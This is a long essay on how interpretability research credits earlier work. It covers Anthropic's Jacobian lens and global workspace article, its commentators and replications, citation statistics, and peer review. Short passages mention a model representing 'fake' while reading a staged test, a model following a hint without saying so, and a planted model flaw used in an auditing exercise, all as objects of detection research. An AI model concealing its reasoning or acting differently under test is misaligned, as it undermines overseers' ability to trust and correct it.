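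Averaging the derivative also keeps later steps of the reasoning out of the reading. Suppose x is 1 in texts about spiders and 0 in all others, and later layers use x as the score for "spider" and max(0, 4x − 2) as the score for "eight". In a text about spiders, "spider" scores 1 and "eight" scores 2, so a correction fitted to the final scores reads x = 1 as "eight". The derivative of the "eight" score is 4 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 0, so if one text in a hundred is about spiders, it averages 0.04. The derivative of the "spider" score is always 1, so the J-lens reads "spider". The flat stretch in the "eight" score helps here, although such stretches make attribution patching miss real effects.

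Gurnee and colleagues present the J-lens as a combination of earlier ideas. They credit the logit lens for reading middle layers with the output matrix, the tuned lens for correcting each layer, and Hernandez and colleagues for averaging derivatives. Hernandez's team had used averaged derivatives for single relations, such as the one from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". Gurnee and colleagues also mention that Li and colleagues had already used the logit lens to find the intermediate step of a two-step question, and had redirected the answer by changing that step. By the four tests for rediscovery, the J-lens is an adaptation with no obvious credit gap.

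An informal post can still be credited years later, as the logit lens shows. Anthropic's team still credits the method by name after six years. The name probably helped, because later methods were named the tuned lens, the future lens, the backward lens and the Jacobian lens, and anyone who looks up one of these will soon come across the logit lens. The early literature on probing, by contrast, is scattered under several unrelated terms.

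### What the team found with the lens

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel without our awareness. We become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processors can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude. The J-lens gives one direction for each token, and the J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually 25 at most.

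The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". They had chosen the directions for their effect on the model's words, so this isn't very surprising. The more informative result is that other representations of the same concepts had so little effect. The researchers split the activation for each concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping along it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps of the same size along the remainder.

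The team also found words in the J-space that the model didn't say, such as "fake" when it was reading a staged test scenario. They suggest using the lens in safety audits to look for hidden reasoning, though they don't think it would catch everything. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

### The invited commentators

Anthropic collected three commentaries in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, wrote one. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, wrote another. Neel Nanda wrote the third.

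In late May and early June, Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project. In their commentary, they mark the passages about results they received after their first draft. For example, they had objected that the J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, while human working memory holds three or four. Further analysis suggested that these concepts amounted to about six coherent ideas.

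Dehaene and Naccache also proposed tests from human psychology. Anthropic adapted one of them, giving the model a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower and asking it to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the prefrontal cortex's role in holding back an automatic response.

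Journal referees ask for extra experiments in much the same way, and the ones requested here improved the article. But Dehaene and Naccache had a stake in the outcome. They call the finding a landmark because it gives their own theory a mechanistic, testable version. Dehaene also discloses that Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, helped with the first draft of the commentary.

Butlin and colleagues were more reserved. They found strong evidence that the models have some representations they can report and reason with, but weren't fully convinced that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and where it goes. Gurnee and colleagues had pointed out that J-lens directions influence unusually many parts of the network. Butlin and colleagues replied that the lens selects directions with large effects, so the directions could all be influential without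 having much else in common. They also noted that many useful concepts have no single-token name, so the lens may underestimate how much a real workspace would hold.

### Nanda's replication

The third commentary, which Nanda also posted on LessWrong as *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), divides the article into four claims. Nanda was persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the J-lens reads this memory better than the logit lens does. Nanda was somewhat persuaded that the J-lens is useful in practice, mainly for suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour, and gave no strong opinion on whether the memory resembles a global workspace.

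Working from an advance draft, Nanda also tested the method with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, two researchers in a mentoring programme. They built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 short texts instead of 1,000.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the concept the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to keep a concept in mind | Moderate success |
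| Distinct blocks of layers | Somewhat similar, but less clean |
| Multilingual prompts; misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word association | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the final answer worked better |
| Poetry; arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda describes this as replicating the core claims. That seems fair for reporting concepts and for multilingual prompts, but generous for multi-step reasoning. Poetry and arithmetic were among the Claude results Nanda had found most convincing. They failed on Qwen, which Nanda thinks may be because of experimental error or because Qwen is a weaker model.

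The two-step questions show why the difference matters. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first work out "France" and then "Paris". If swapping France for another country changes the capital, that suggests the model used the intermediate step. But the directions for France and Paris may be similar, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country worked much better than swapping the capital, which is hard to explain by similarity alone. In Qwen, swapping the capital always worked better, so the experiment couldn't rule out similarity. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy.

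Nanda works for Google DeepMind, an Anthropic competitor, which makes the praise more credible. But Nanda also co-wrote the 2021 article on transformers with Anthropic's team. The commentary and the LessWrong review are the same text, so they count as one check.

### Readers whom nobody invited

A self-described beginner compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two small versions of GPT-2 and posted the results on LessWrong. They measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would go on to predict. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 layers of the larger one. Fitting the J-lens on five times as much text didn't help.

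This result is weaker evidence against Anthropic than it looks. Gurnee and colleagues regard reading the final prediction too early as a fault of the tuned lens, so even a good J-lens could do worse on this test. They also say they don't know whether small models have a workspace. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting the next few tokens, which is closer to its purpose. The failure is a good reason not to assume the method works on every language model.

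A commenter on Nanda's review reported testing whether the J-lens could help detect when another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had followed a hint without saying so. A detector based on the J-lens scored 0.746 and one based on word frequencies scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the commenter's criteria, fixed in advance, had required. Counting words had also been hard to beat in AxBench.

The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel (2026), in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, made a more basic objection. Researchers test a theory of consciousness by comparing what it predicts people are conscious of with what people report. Under a theory where being conscious of something just means being able to report it, the prediction and the report can never disagree, so no experiment can refute the theory. Hoel thinks Anthropic built its measure on such a theory, because the J-lens finds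 whatever the model is disposed to say.

Hoel also questions the boundaries of the workspace. The last few layers contain much reportable information, but Gurnee and colleagues exclude them because they represent the next word directly. They admit they drew this boundary "somewhat post-hoc". In the article, the layers of Sonnet 4.5 fall into three sharp blocks, with the workspace in the middle. Someone else ran Anthropic's code on several open models, and Hoel couldn't see the same three blocks in the results. Hoel doesn't put much weight on this analysis, but Nanda's team also found messier bands in Qwen.

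The first objection is a serious problem for using the J-space as evidence of consciousness. It is less of a problem for the claim about working memory, because those experiments could have failed. The team chose directions for their effect on the model's output, and changing them might have altered that output without affecting internal reasoning. Hoel asks how anything reportable could fail to be involved in internal reasoning. But Butlin and colleagues, who had doubts of their own, thought nobody could have predicted the effects from the lens's definition.

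Hoel expects the article will never go through peer review and complains that it is too big for a commentator to deal with quickly. Hoel thinks publishing science on blogs has made research harder to tell apart from press releases. Hoel also discloses starting an organisation to develop better theories of consciousness.

### What a journal would have done

Anthropic chose its own commentators, whereas a journal editor would have chosen the referees. Readers can't tell whether anyone turned the invitation down. The acknowledgements list 23 outside people who gave feedback on drafts. They include all seven people who wrote the three commentaries and Michael Graziano, who is known for a rival theory of consciousness, but not Hoel.

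Unlike referees, Anthropic's commentators couldn't hold the article back, but they had some leverage because Anthropic had agreed to publish their signed comments alongside it. Butlin and colleagues used this to say publicly that the evidence for a workspace was incomplete, whereas a referee's doubts about an accepted paper often go unpublished.

But few referees would have tried to replicate the work. According to *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), reviewers often lack the time or resources to run code even when authors share it. Nanda's team repeated several experiments before the article came out, and Anthropic released code that let outsiders do the same afterwards. They could only test models other than Claude, since Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, but a journal's referees would have had the same problem.

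Nobody seems to have been assigned to look for missing references. None of the three commentaries has a section on how the article treats earlier interpretability research. Most of the 23 people study consciousness or philosophy. The closest to the NLP interpretability community is probably Thomas Icard, who worked on causal abstraction with Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts. A commenter under Nanda's review pointed to related work on a "detached Jacobian", but the article's survey of earlier work already covers it. The article credits earlier work well because its authors were thorough, and little would have stopped a less thorough team from omitting references.

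### Two reviewed papers, one mechanism

Peer review has its own failures. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two reviewed papers that explained the same mechanism in incompatible ways. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda published an account of how small networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining things, such as finding the one shuffle of a pack of cards that gives the same result as two shuffles in a row. In 2024 Stander and colleagues contradicted that account. Both papers looked credible, but in 2025 Wilson Wu and colleagues found that each was only partly right, and that differences in experimental method had made the two impossible to compare directly.

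Referees unsurprisingly missed this, because they usually judge one manuscript at a time, from what its authors chose to report. Finding it required a third paper that studied both accounts together, and that paper came two years after the first. Until then, a reader who trusted any peer-reviewed paper could have believed either account.

### Proposals from 2026

Lan and colleagues propose supplementing the usual peer review with continuous review on a public platform, where researchers could post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results at any time and link them to the papers they concern. People already share such things on LessWrong, Discord and Twitter, but these posts can disappear and are hard for newcomers to find. Reviewers would build a public record of their work, which might motivate them to review. Researchers would debate which checks a study needs and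 gradually turn the best ones into guidelines.

The platform would also record which earlier results each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would flag every claim that relied on it. This record could also help with credit, because readers could trace a claim to the experiment behind it, which they can't do with an ordinary citation to a whole paper. But it would only work if people entered the right origins. When Lan and colleagues describe activation patching, they cite only Meng's 2022 paper, much as Nanda's glossary had done.

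They ask for minimal guidelines that the community can revise or drop, which is their answer to the worry that standards would stifle a young field. A harder problem is that the platform needs many active users and, as they acknowledge, has none yet.

Bai and colleagues have made more progress with a different approach, in which AI agents run the code behind a paper. Their system checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, whether a rerun gives the same results, and whether the findings hold for new data or another model. They tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 written by people.

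Human judges found 87 failures in the 30 projects. The system found 67 of them and 51 more that the judges had missed. It agreed with the judges on more than 80% of checks, but on only about 45% when it could not see or could not run the code. In one project, a rerun gave a correlation of 0.72 where the report had 0.66, and the original agent had used only some of the examples. Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, often because of a missing package or a mismatch in the code.

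The three human judges were authors of the paper, and only one of them looked at each project. The system also ran every check three times and recorded a failure if any run failed, which makes false alarms more likely. Two-thirds of the projects came from AI agents, so we can't infer much about published papers from the 90% figure. Even so, the drop to 45% is good evidence that reviewers miss a lot when they only read. None of the three kinds of check covers credit to earlier work. Bai and colleagues mention other AI reviewers that can spot invented references, but a reviewer has to know the literature to find a missing one.

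Barez and colleagues took a simpler step in their November 2026 survey, whose overview of interpretability methods marks citations to formally published work in orange and citations to unreviewed work in green. The colours are a rough guide to how much checking a work has had. The two papers that contradicted each other would be orange, while the global workspace article, which had seven named commentators and a partial replication, would be green. The survey also gives the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses a section each, in that order, so students will learn about the J-lens together with its forerunners.

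## What citation data show

The disputes over probing, steering and sparse autoencoders each concern a handful of papers, and people probably remember the worst omissions best. Reference counts across thousands of papers are less selective, and can show whether company-backed work gets more citations than other work and whether it cites too little outside research. They can't show whether an author owed a particular citation, because a reference that credits a method counts the same as one in a list of twelve references.

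### Papers with company funding

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, including the two main NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, and the machine learning conferences ICML and ICLR. The summary gives the period as 1998 to 2022, but a table dates the same papers to the last five years, and most of the results concern 2018 to 2022.

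Gnewuch and colleagues identified each paper's funders using Scopus, a database of journals and conferences that extracts funders' names from the acknowledgements. One person reviewed the names that appeared often and marked a funder as a company if it was neither public nor non-profit. Software then looked for those company names among the rarer funders. Although the study's title refers to Big Tech, the researchers counted any company.

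The study sorts papers by who funded them, not by who wrote them. A university paper that lists a Google grant counts as company-funded. A paper by Google staff may list no funder, since a salary isn't a grant, and would then count as unfunded. The study is therefore a poor guide to the difference between companies and universities.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index | h5-index as share of papers |
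|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 12% |
| Other funder | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 4% |
| None found | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 2% |

Gnewuch and colleagues emphasise the last column, which they describe as the share of papers with high citation impact. That share depends on each group's h5-index, the largest number h such that h of the group's papers from the five years have at least h citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a paper with another funder needed 893.

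The measure also favours small groups. Suppose a group has 100 papers, and the most cited has 100 citations, the second 50, the third 33, and so on. Ten papers have at least ten citations each, so h is 10 and the share is 10%. If the group adds another 100 papers with the same citation counts, h rises only to 14 and the share falls to 7%.

The medians don't have this problem, and the median for company-funded papers is still about twice that for papers with other funding. This may be partly because companies produce widely used and cited tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. Companies also hire people who are already well known, so the Matthew effect may contribute, but citation totals can't separate it from the usefulness of the work. Funding predicts little about how often a single paper is cited. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations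 and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

### Do they cite only each other?

Gnewuch and colleagues also introduce a citation preference ratio, which compares the citations a group receives with what its size would lead one to expect:

CPR(f) = C(f) / (C × N_f / N).

The citation ratio for a type of funding is its papers' share of all citations divided by their share of all papers. If a tenth of the papers have company funding and they receive 12% of the citations, the ratio is 1.2. The ratio for company-funded papers rose above 1 in 2021. Unfunded papers had an even higher ratio until 2022, which is hard to reconcile with their median of ten citations, and Gnewuch and colleagues don't explain it.

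The study measured insularity as the share of company-funded papers' references that go to other company-funded papers, minus the average share of references to company-funded papers across all three funding groups. For example, if the share were 15% for company-funded papers and 12% for each of the other groups, the average would be 13% and the difference 2 percentage points, which is also the difference the study found.

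The paper's full title says that company-funded work shows "greater insularity", but the other two groups favoured papers from their own group more strongly on the same measure. Those groups are much larger, which may leave more room for a difference in percentage points. Even so, this is weak evidence that company money makes researchers ignore work from outside their group.

The effect on the age of references is also small. The average reference was 4.79 years old in company-funded papers, 4.92 in papers with other funding, and 5.03 in unfunded ones (one table gives 5.08). The gap of about three months between company-funded and unfunded papers can't explain why an article from 2023 would leave out the probing literature of 2016 to 2020, much of which was no older than the average reference.

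These data have limited bearing on interpretability, which the study doesn't separate from the rest of AI. They end in 2022, before most of the disputes over credit. Scopus lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, so Gnewuch and colleagues replaced it with ICML. The sample contains only conference papers, so it excludes articles published only on Anthropic's website. Gnewuch and colleagues suspect that such publishing is growing, because the share of conference papers with company funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022.

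### How well known the linguists' work was

In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues studied interpretability directly, though only within NLP, to find out whether it had influenced the rest of the field. They took every ACL and EMNLP paper from 2018 to 2023 and collected citations through Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, which produced a network of 185,384 papers. A classifier assigned topics to the papers outside the original set. In two checks of how well it recognised interpretability, it was right 78% and 88% of the time. Their definition of interpretability is broad and includes studies of models' limitations and robustness, so many of the papers don't examine activations.

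A few famous papers can dominate a citation total, so Mosbach and colleagues measured how often a random interpretability paper has more citations than a random paper on another topic from the same year. For 2023, an interpretability paper had more citations than a machine translation paper 57.1% of the time. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability papers by this measure that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other topics.

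They also measured how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others. By this measure, interpretability was the second most central topic at the two conferences, again behind large language models.

Mosbach and colleagues then surveyed 138 people in NLP in the spring of 2024, most of whom didn't work on interpretability. Of those who didn't, 60% said interpretability gave them research ideas. All but five respondents considered it important, but the survey went out partly through the team's own networks and probably attracted people who already liked the subject. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its contribution to progress in NLP lower than the others did.

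The linguists' work was therefore easy to find for anyone who followed NLP. If the mechanistic community didn't know it, as Saphra and Wiegreffe report, that can't be because it was obscure within NLP. Mosbach and colleagues don't separate mechanistic authors from others, so their network doesn't show how often each community cites the other.

### What the indexes leave out

Every such study depends on an index, and an index with no record of an article misses the citations both to and from it. Suppose a lab-hosted article has 100 references, and 1,000 later papers cite it. If the index omits the article, the lab loses credit for 1,000 citations and seems less influential than it is. The people the article cites also lose 100 citations between them, which makes the lab appear to credit others less than it does.

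How likely this is depends on the index. Scopus covers mainly journals and conferences, so an article that exists only on a lab's website normally has no record there. OpenAlex, a free database, has a similar gap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which compares companies with universities, reports that OpenAlex omitted papers on company websites and contained nothing from Anthropic. The researchers had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's articles from the companies' sites. Semantic Scholar can count a lab article's references only if it has a record of the article and has extracted the reference list correctly, so the network that Mosbach and colleagues built may also lack some citations from labs.

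Google Scholar is more open to this kind of publishing, since it accepts technical reports and preprints from any website its software can read. According to its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, each article must have its own web address. The title, authors and date should be in machine-readable tags, or at least laid out conventionally. References should be in a numbered list under a heading such as "References", without comments mixed in. If the software misreads this information, Google Scholar may rank the article lower or leave it out.

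An interactive article can meet all of these conditions if its authors take care. Collections of short notes are harder to index, because Google Scholar can't properly handle several papers on one page. Anthropic's monthly updates often put several results by different authors on a single page, so a search may not find them separately. Google Scholar also usually takes six to nine months to update an article it already has, so a reference that a lab adds after a complaint could be missing from the citation count for most of a year.

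Split citation counts are less of a concern for papers with two versions, such as the one by Cunningham and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, because Google Scholar groups the versions and combines their citations.

Overall, the errors probably make the labs look less influential than they are. A few lab-hosted articles are among the most widely read work in interpretability, so each missing record can remove many citations. The data are even less reliable for judging how well labs credit academics. If an index shows no citations from Anthropic to ACL papers, that is most likely because it doesn't include Anthropic's articles.

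### Safety research in 2025 and 2026

Strauss and colleagues filled the gap by hand, so their figures are the best available on the labs' share of citations. They examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by authors at five companies and six leading American universities. Of these papers, 1,178 dealt with safety or reliability. They divided each paper's citations among institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each, so OpenAI would get half the citations if two of a paper's four authors worked there.

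Across generative AI, the companies had 1,527 papers and 119,845 citations, and the universities had 3,578 papers and 78,858 citations. That is about 78 citations per paper for the companies and 22 for the universities. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

A large citation gap between company and academic papers doesn't necessarily mean that academics get too little credit. Many company papers present models or methods that thousands of people use and should cite. To show that academics get less credit than they should, someone would have to compare citation counts for company and academic papers that made the same contribution.

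Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. They analyzed co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, rather than citations, which they consider a noisier sign of engagement. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, more than chance would explain, and 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the fields. The division is less sharp than these figures suggest, because about half of the researchers with at least two papers had a record that mixed safety and ethics.

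The same method would work for studying the split between the mechanistic and NLP communities, which people on both sides describe as largely social. Roytburg and Miller's figures don't measure that split, since members of either community could count as safety researchers. The figures also exclude preprints and everything the labs publish only on their websites.

A more recent study, *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), compares safety papers that introduce a benchmark with those that don't. Papers without a benchmark had slightly more citations on average, and both kinds had influenced more than four scientific fields. The study doesn't separate companies from universities, or interpretability from other safety work.

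Such studies rarely isolate mechanistic interpretability, partly because the papers are hard to find automatically. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that searching for "mechanistic interpretability" brought up papers unrelated to neural networks, because other sciences also study mechanisms. Adding "neural networks" to the search excluded relevant papers that didn't use the expected words. This problem is worse for questions about credit, since the most interesting papers are those that used a method before it got its current name.

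### Sixty entries from Anthropic's bibliography

Individual reference lists are easier to check. The articles on Anthropic's site share a bibliography file, and its final entries include many works on consciousness. Anthropic's team probably added these for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The table shows this report's count of the last 60 entries by type and year.

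| Type | Before 2016 | 2016–2020 | 2021–2023 | 2024–2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL venue | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Other conference, workshop or journal | 9 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 22 |
| Book | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Preprint, or no venue given | 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 19 |
| Anthropic's own site | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LessWrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

More than half of the entries are from reviewed venues, counting three workshop papers that Barez and colleagues would class as unreviewed. The nine early journal articles are about human minds rather than neural networks. Of the 13 entries from ACL venues, four are datasets for training and testing models. The other nine are about language models' internals, including Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and the 2021 paper on amnesic probing. By 2026, Anthropic's team clearly knew some of the linguists' most important warnings about probes.

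The count probably understates how often the team cites itself, because works that earlier Anthropic articles had already cited, including much of the team's own research, appear further up in the file. The file may also include works that the article doesn't cite. References for the 2021 article on transformers are mixed with later ones in the same file, so a comparable count for that article would require its printed reference list.

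Even two complete reference lists couldn't show whether Anthropic had become better at citing academics. An article about consciousness needs different references from one about attention heads, and two articles are too few to distinguish a change in citation habits from a change of subject. The lists also wouldn't show whether universities do any better.

A better test would hold the method constant. Someone could collect papers that use probes, for example, sort them by community (mechanistic or NLP) and by whether they were peer reviewed, and check by hand how many cite Belinkov's review or any other study of what probes can and can't show. Reviewed papers from mechanistic groups at universities would be the most informative, because they come from the same community as Anthropic's articles but went through peer review.

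## Whether credit gaps change the direction and pace of safety research

A missing citation is unfair to the person it leaves out, but the research may still go on exactly as it would have anyway. Saphra and Wiegreffe think more is at stake, and call the divide between the communities "worth bridging for the sake of scientific progress". They don't spell out how missing credit would hold progress up. An argument that it does would need four premises:

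- Newcomers read what popular guides and articles cite, so they miss the older literature.
- Because they miss it, they repeat mistakes it warned about.
- A few labs decide which methods become popular, so many groups make the same mistakes at once.
- Jobs, grants and students follow credit, so people who know the older literature lose influence, change their label or leave the topic.

### What newcomers read

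Saphra and Wiegreffe cite three introductions from 2023 and 2024 as examples of guides that start their account of language models in 2021 or 2022. Neel Nanda wrote or co-wrote two of them, so one person's reading can shape what a large share of newcomers see first.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dates the field's early era to 2014–2020, when it studied vision models, and then moves directly to the company's decision to study language. In footnotes, he credits Sanjeev Arora's group with the basic idea of superposition and acknowledges that his history is incomplete. The essay does not say that linguists had already spent five years looking inside language models.

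The guides have since improved. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda (2025) still apologises for linking so often to his own work, which he says is what he knows best. But two of the four techniques he calls essential are linear probes and activation patching. In the guide's key exercise, beginners describe each technique to a language model that has been given a 2024 primer by Ferrando and colleagues, and ask it for corrections. Saphra and Wiegreffe count Ferrando among the NLP researchers, so a beginner who does the exercise now learns some of the field from an NLP perspective.

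There is direct evidence of what some guides left out, but we can only guess whether beginners with a longer reading list would have run different experiments.

### How long old lessons took to return

If newcomers had known every old warning, they could have applied it as soon as a new method appeared, so the relevant delay runs from the method's arrival to the first time somebody applied the warning to it. The table gives rough delays for three lessons and, for comparison, the time linguists took to learn each lesson about probes, which they had been training on deep networks since 2016.

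| Lesson | Linguists, on probes | Later researchers, on a newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the result with one from an untrained or random network | 2018, after 2 years | Sparse autoencoders (autumn 2023): informally at once, with measurements by early 2025 |
| Test whether the network uses what the method finds | 2018, after 2 years | Sparse autoencoders: calls for such tests in 2024, after about a year |
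| Ask what a successful probe has really picked up | 2019, after 3 years | Contrast-consistent search (December 2022): 2023, after about a year |

The later researchers were no slower than the linguists. The older literature could have saved them little more than a year in these cases, although a year represented more labour by 2024 because many more people were working on the new methods. Three well-known lessons aren't a representative sample, and a first test can go unnoticed for a long time.

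The comparison with random networks shows how hard it is to blame a delay on missing references. Anthropic's team thought of it in 2023 and trained an autoencoder on a transformer with random weights. The team could interpret only the features for single tokens, and took this as a sign that the features from the trained model were real. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites a later study by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on random models produced interpretable features.

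Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, went further by randomizing parts of the autoencoder itself. They first used artificial data, so that they knew the true directions. The data had 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four current autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth found 43%.

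They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Some versions kept the encoder or the decoder fixed at its random starting values, and others let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their starting values. These restricted versions scored almost as well as normal ones on the usual tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features were, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits.

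The versions with limited movement are less random than they may sound. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction within this limit can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could still change the directions substantially. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the usual tests than against autoencoders.

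In 2018, linguists published the same kind of warning about probes, and Adebayo and colleagues published one about saliency maps. The mechanistic interpretability community owes its name partly to results like Adebayo's, so it could have learned this lesson without reading the ACL proceedings. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites Adebayo's paper as a forerunner, and also cites a 2021 study in which neurons in BERT seemed to have clear meanings only because the researchers had looked at a single dataset.

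The newcomers did better than their predecessors in at least one area, interpreting attention. In 2019, linguists argued about whether attention patterns explain what a model does. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that mechanistic researchers still interpret attention heads, but more often back up their interpretations with causal tests.

### Many groups, one method

The labs' influence on what others study is well documented. Strauss and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for topic, a company paper on generative AI has about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with at most about 2% for a university paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven pieces of work that followed Anthropic's 2023 article on sparse autoencoders within about a year, and seven by NLP researchers on sparse representations from 2018 to 2023. The contrast is large, though these are examples and not a full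 count.

Nanda agrees that the field has fads, which he describes as lines of research that are popular for a year or so until people find their limits. He includes small refinements of sparse autoencoders, some of them in papers he worked on. He thinks these refinements made some sense while the method might still have transformed the field and each paper taught people something. His guide recommends other topics, such as models that researchers have deliberately given a hidden goal and models that reason at length before answering. This advice is sensible, but it also means the head of a lab's team is telling newcomers what to work on.

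However, the wave of autoencoder research is a poor example of harm from missing credit. The article that started it cited the older work on word vectors unusually well, and people still took up the method. More attention to the 2018 paper on autoencoders for word vectors would not have made the method look less promising, since that paper reported good results. People joined in because a famous lab had striking results, and better references would not have changed that.

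### Grants, jobs and the label

The evidence that credit steers careers is mostly testimony. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities associated with effective altruism have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. They quote Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech, who found in 2024 that the topic excited incoming PhD students most. They also describe the mentoring programme MATS as a main way into the field for people from outside machine learning.

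A few mentors have a lot of influence in this system. By 2025, when the field had grown to hundreds of people, Nanda had mentored about 50 in four years, according to the host who interviewed him on a podcast by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Nanda tells newcomers that public research is their best credential, whether they do it in a prestigious PhD programme or alone. References from people the employer already trusts also help, which is one reason he recommends mentoring programmes. He also says that mechanistic interpretability researchers care less about peer review than people in most academic fields do.

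Citations hardly feature in this advice. A student with a good project and a well-connected mentor can get a job at a lab before anybody has cited the project. An unfair reference list probably hurts university researchers, whose promotions may depend on citation counts, more than it hurts the people labs hire.

Sources disagree about whether academics have adopted the label "mechanistic." Saphra and Wiegreffe say their NLP colleagues increasingly have. A year later, *Unboxing the Black Box* reported that academia had not broadly adopted the term. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* falls between the two, describing a field still deeply associated with Anthropic and the safety community but increasingly established in academic labs. Perhaps the term has spread among people who study language models but not much beyond them.

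None of these works names a linguist who gave up interpretability for lack of credit. Some linguists may have left for that reason, since people rarely announce such decisions. But a researcher who relabels a project to win a grant is responding to the funder, and would have the same reason to do so even if every paper in the field cited all the relevant prior work.

### What the newer community brought

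Saphra and Wiegreffe, who complain about reinvention, also credit the mechanistic community with interpretability's new popularity and warn colleagues not to take it for granted. More than 600 people attended the mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS in 2025, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. Linguists had drawn a similar number of sign-ups to BlackboxNLP seven years earlier, so interest already existed before the newcomers arrived, but they brought in people from mathematics, physics and the safety movement who might never have gone to an ACL conference.

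Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that people worried about catastrophic risk also question the value of interpretability. If the safety community turned away from it, they write, some of the more generous funding might disappear, but they expect many researchers to carry on regardless.

The labs can also do research that nobody else can, because outsiders can't see the activations of a closed model. Amodei says Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One Anthropic team also planted a flaw in a model, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools. A university group could try this on an open model, but couldn't check whether the tools work on the product people use.

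Much other research doesn't need this access. Amodei invites academics into the field partly because they can study many questions without huge computing resources. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder for about 12 hours on a single graphics card, and cast doubt on tests that much richer groups had relied on.

Defenders of the newer community can also argue that repeating old work isn't always a waste. Nanda calls deliberate replication "completely reasonable" and objects only to doing it by accident. Accidental replication can also confirm a result, but communities that don't read each other's work spend the effort without learning that their results agree.

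### Read less, experiment more

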